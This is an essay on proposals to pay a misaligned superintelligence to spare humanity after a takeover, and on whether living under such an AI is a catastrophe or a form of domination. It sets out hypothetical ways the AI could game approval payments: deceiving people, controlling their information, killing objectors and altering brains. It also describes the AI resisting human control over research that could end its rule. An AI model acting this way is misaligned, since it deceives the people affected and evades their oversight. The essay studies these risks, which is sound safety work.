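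Fair persuasion by a superintelligence is hard to define. Two people who hear the same arguments in a different order may settle on different views, and both may be satisfied with their reasoning. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would approve of on reflection. An AI that could foresee where each conversation would lead would be choosing among those answers, even if it decided to say nothing.

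Directly altering people's minds is a clearer case. Greenblatt counts it as death if, without informed consent, the AI either turns someone into an extremely different person or does something that the person would consider at least as bad as dying. This seems right for a change as large as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. The people whose approval would have meant something would be gone, and their replacements would approve only because the AI made them that way.

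Gradual changes are harder to classify. An AI might offer a man a treatment that makes him slightly less resentful, then another a year later, and so on until he has taken twenty. He might agree to each later treatment because the earlier ones had made him more agreeable. But he might have refused the first if he had known about the other nineteen. Payers would have to decide whether to ask if he endorses the outcome before the first treatment or after the last.

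The AI might want the survivors' approval even if nobody offered it anything in return. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI could end up with preferences about people because people were so prominent in its training. One respondent to the notes suggests an AI might care a little about creating "lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant". Such an AI might keep people alive but prefer them needy and easy to please.

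### Paying an AI for survivors' approval

Those offering the bargain could make part of the reward depend on how many survivors approve. This would help with the gaps in Matolcsi's wording, because the AI would have a reason to ask people what they wanted, restore the power grid, cure their children and let them travel. The terms could also change with people's wishes, instead of preserving the world of 2024.

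But the AI would look for the cheapest way to raise approval. Suppose the payers offer ten planets multiplied by the share of people who approve, and their branch again has a weight of one in five, so that each planet the AI gives up in its own branch counts as 0.8. If the AI leaves people alone, 60 percent approve. If it gives up the equivalent of a tenth of a planet to improve their lives, 90 percent approve. If it uses a thousandth of a planet to control what they read and hear, 99 percent approve. Leaving aside the loss from sparing Earth, which is the same in each case, the AI's gains are:

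- 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2 planets for leaving people alone;
- 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.72 for improving their lives;
- 10 × 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.001 × 0.8 ≈ 1.98 for controlling their information.

The offer gives the AI a good reason to improve people's lives but a slightly stronger reason to deceive them. If those offering the reward withhold all of it whenever they detect deception, an AI that maximizes its expected gains will prefer honest improvements as long as it expects more than about 13 percent of deceivers to be caught. This threshold is based on invented figures, and it would be much higher if honest improvements used more resources or persuaded fewer people.

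Deception is only one way to raise the score. Each safeguard in this table would block a different method, but none is complete.

| How the AI could raise approval | A safeguard | What the safeguard would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the people who object | Count everyone alive before the takeover, and count the dead as objecting | The treatment of people born later |
| Make life miserable, then relieve it | Compare conditions with those of 2024 | People who were already badly off in 2024 |
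| Hide or distort the facts | Take people out of the test, tell them everything and ask again | Deception that begins after the test |
| Bring up children to be grateful | Ask people from before the takeover to judge the result | Good changes that older people dislike |
| Alter people's brains | Compare their brains before and after, and pay nothing for altered people | Changes that the AI brings about through culture |

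Most of these safeguards work only in a test simulation. Matolcsi would prefer to use volunteers or unfeeling imitations there, but they could not show how real people would judge the AI after a lifetime under its rule. Nobody will count the votes in base reality, so the AI would have to write a lasting concern for free and honest approval into its own code, and the other party to the bargain would have to judge from the code whether that concern would last a billion years.

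Payers could reduce the temptation by using approval as a minimum requirement rather than a score. Matolcsi's condition that inhabitants "don't really disapprove" comes close to this. Under such a requirement, the AI gains nothing by making people love a change they already tolerate. It would still gain by silencing people who hated the change, so payers might do better to reward conditions that let people make up their own minds. They could require the AI to tell people what it did during the takeover, and to leave them free to publish, organize and teach their children that the AI should never have taken power. Inspectors can check these conditions more easily than they can check whether people's approval is sincere.

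### Whether living without power is a catastrophe

Even survivors who could speak freely might disagree about how much they had lost. Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe to include the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By Ord's definition, confining people to one planet when they might have settled 10²² stars is a catastrophe even if nobody dies. By Bostrom's, whether this is a catastrophe depends partly on what the AI does with those stars, because the AI also originated on Earth, though filling the universe with paperclips would still count as one.

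In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a commenter, apparently the LessWrong user habryka, argues that losing humanity's future would be vastly worse than a few billion deaths. The deaths would undo a few decades of population growth, which the commenter calls "basically nothing in the big picture". The commenter thinks most people would agree, because they believe each generation should look after the future for the next.

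The reply's author doubts that ordinary people think on this scale. The author suspects, but isn't sure, that most people would not consider the outcome extremely bad if the AI eventually left humans in control of Earth and the solar system, and neither side offered survey evidence.

The reply's author does not share the relaxed view attributed to ordinary people, and calls a misaligned takeover worse than human extinction in, for example, a pandemic. Apes or other relatives of ours might survive a pandemic and evolve to build a new civilization, which the author would trust with the universe more than they would trust an AI.

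Matolcsi calls losing the rest of the universe a huge tragedy, and he also takes the deaths of children seriously. He objects when people who care mainly about losing the universe appeal to those deaths. Soares and Yudkowsky warn parents that AI will probably kill their children. Matolcsi says that anyone who gives this warning but would not spend a billionth of humanity's future resources to save those children should admit that the children are an afterthought. He respects utilitarians who say so openly.

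The disagreement affects what people should do now. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a takeover, which would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates. One project would reduce the chance to 19 percent, and another would leave it unchanged but ensure that a takeover killed nobody. The first would save 40 million lives on average and raise humanity's chance of keeping its future by one percentage point. The second would save 800 million lives on average but preserve almost none of that future. Someone who counts only present lives should prefer the second by a factor of twenty, while someone who values the future in proportion to its resources should prefer the first by an enormous margin.

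Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change people's actions much. In Redwood Research's notes, he says that even without extinction, a takeover would leave humans without power and would probably make the future much less good. Matolcsi quotes with approval a statement by Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback. Christiano gives a takeover about a 50 percent chance of killing billions, but thinks it would probably be a mistake even if it didn't, because society could never reverse it, even if all the survivors came to regret it.

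Losing the stars and losing power are separate complaints. In an essay on agents whose values differ from ours, Carlsmith distinguishes the worry that AIs' values will shape the future from the worry that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend all their money on paperclips. Utilitarians may regret the waste, but liberals would usually say that these people can do what they like with their own property. If such people came to own most of the galaxy by fair means, it isn't obvious that liberals could object.

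The AI in the bargain would have taken the galaxy unfairly. Even if it never killed anyone, it would have overthrown every government and decided alone how much to leave for everyone else. Survivors who cared nothing about distant stars could still object to that.

### Living at another's discretion

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why such people might feel wronged even if the AI never interfered with them. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Power is arbitrary when the people affected have no effective way to control or contest it. For example, a slave's master dominates him even if the master is kind and never gives orders.

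In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a pet isn't free even if it has the run of the house, and that people ruled by a benevolent superintelligent AI would be no freer. A government can hold power without dominating its citizens only if it has to answer their objections and they can remove it when its answers fail, but nobody could remove a superintelligence.

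Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people under a friendly AI to fail it. They would try to please the AI in case it turned against them, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how it would react. Their efforts to please the AI would also distort any survey of whether they approved of it.

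Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would make it wrong to want God to exist, since we could not stop God from interfering in our lives either. Luck concludes that domination may be acceptable if the dominant party gives people as much freedom as possible and interferes only when that is right. If humanity, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every alien civilization that might one day threaten it, an AI that could stop this would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. Children can't control the power their parents have over them, and few people think parents should give it up.

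Even if Luck is right, survivors of a takeover could take little comfort from the argument. Matolcsi's request for minimal interference resembles the first half of Luck's standard, but a paperclip maximizer would interfere only to protect itself or to earn its planets. Luck is not very confident that even a friendly superintelligence would meet the standard.

Unlike Sparrow's AI, the AI in Matolcsi's proposal rewrites its own code so that it can never harm people. Sparrow says that even an AI that never wants to harm us dominates us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that humans could impose such a limit, but that matters less here, since the AI would impose it on itself. Sparrow also wonders whether something so limited would still be an agent. Luck replies that most of us can't form a desire to torture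 a child for fun, and we are still agents.

If the new code worked, the AI would be unable to kill people, so their lives would no longer be at its discretion. But people would not have written the code and could not amend it, and the AI would still decide which research was too dangerous, how closely to watch the researchers, and whether a new kind of person counted as human. On those questions it would remain their master in Pettit's sense. A more rigid code would reduce its discretion, but Sparrow warns that an AI with a fixed idea of our interests might go on serving that idea after our interests had changed.

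The AI's trading partners could ask for code that gives the survivors some control. The AI might have to publish its reasons for every restriction, answer objections, and lift the restriction if an elected assembly still rejected it. On matters such as births, medicine and travel around Earth, the AI would lose almost nothing by agreeing.

The AI would be far less willing to let the survivors' elected assembly overrule it about rival AIs than about daily life. If the payers offer a ten-millionth of their resources and the two branches have equal weight, an AI that values resources linearly will refuse any term that raises its chance of losing everything by more than about one in ten million. An elected assembly could hardly promise to be that careful. The survivors might therefore get a real say over most of their daily lives, but not over research that could end the AI's rule.
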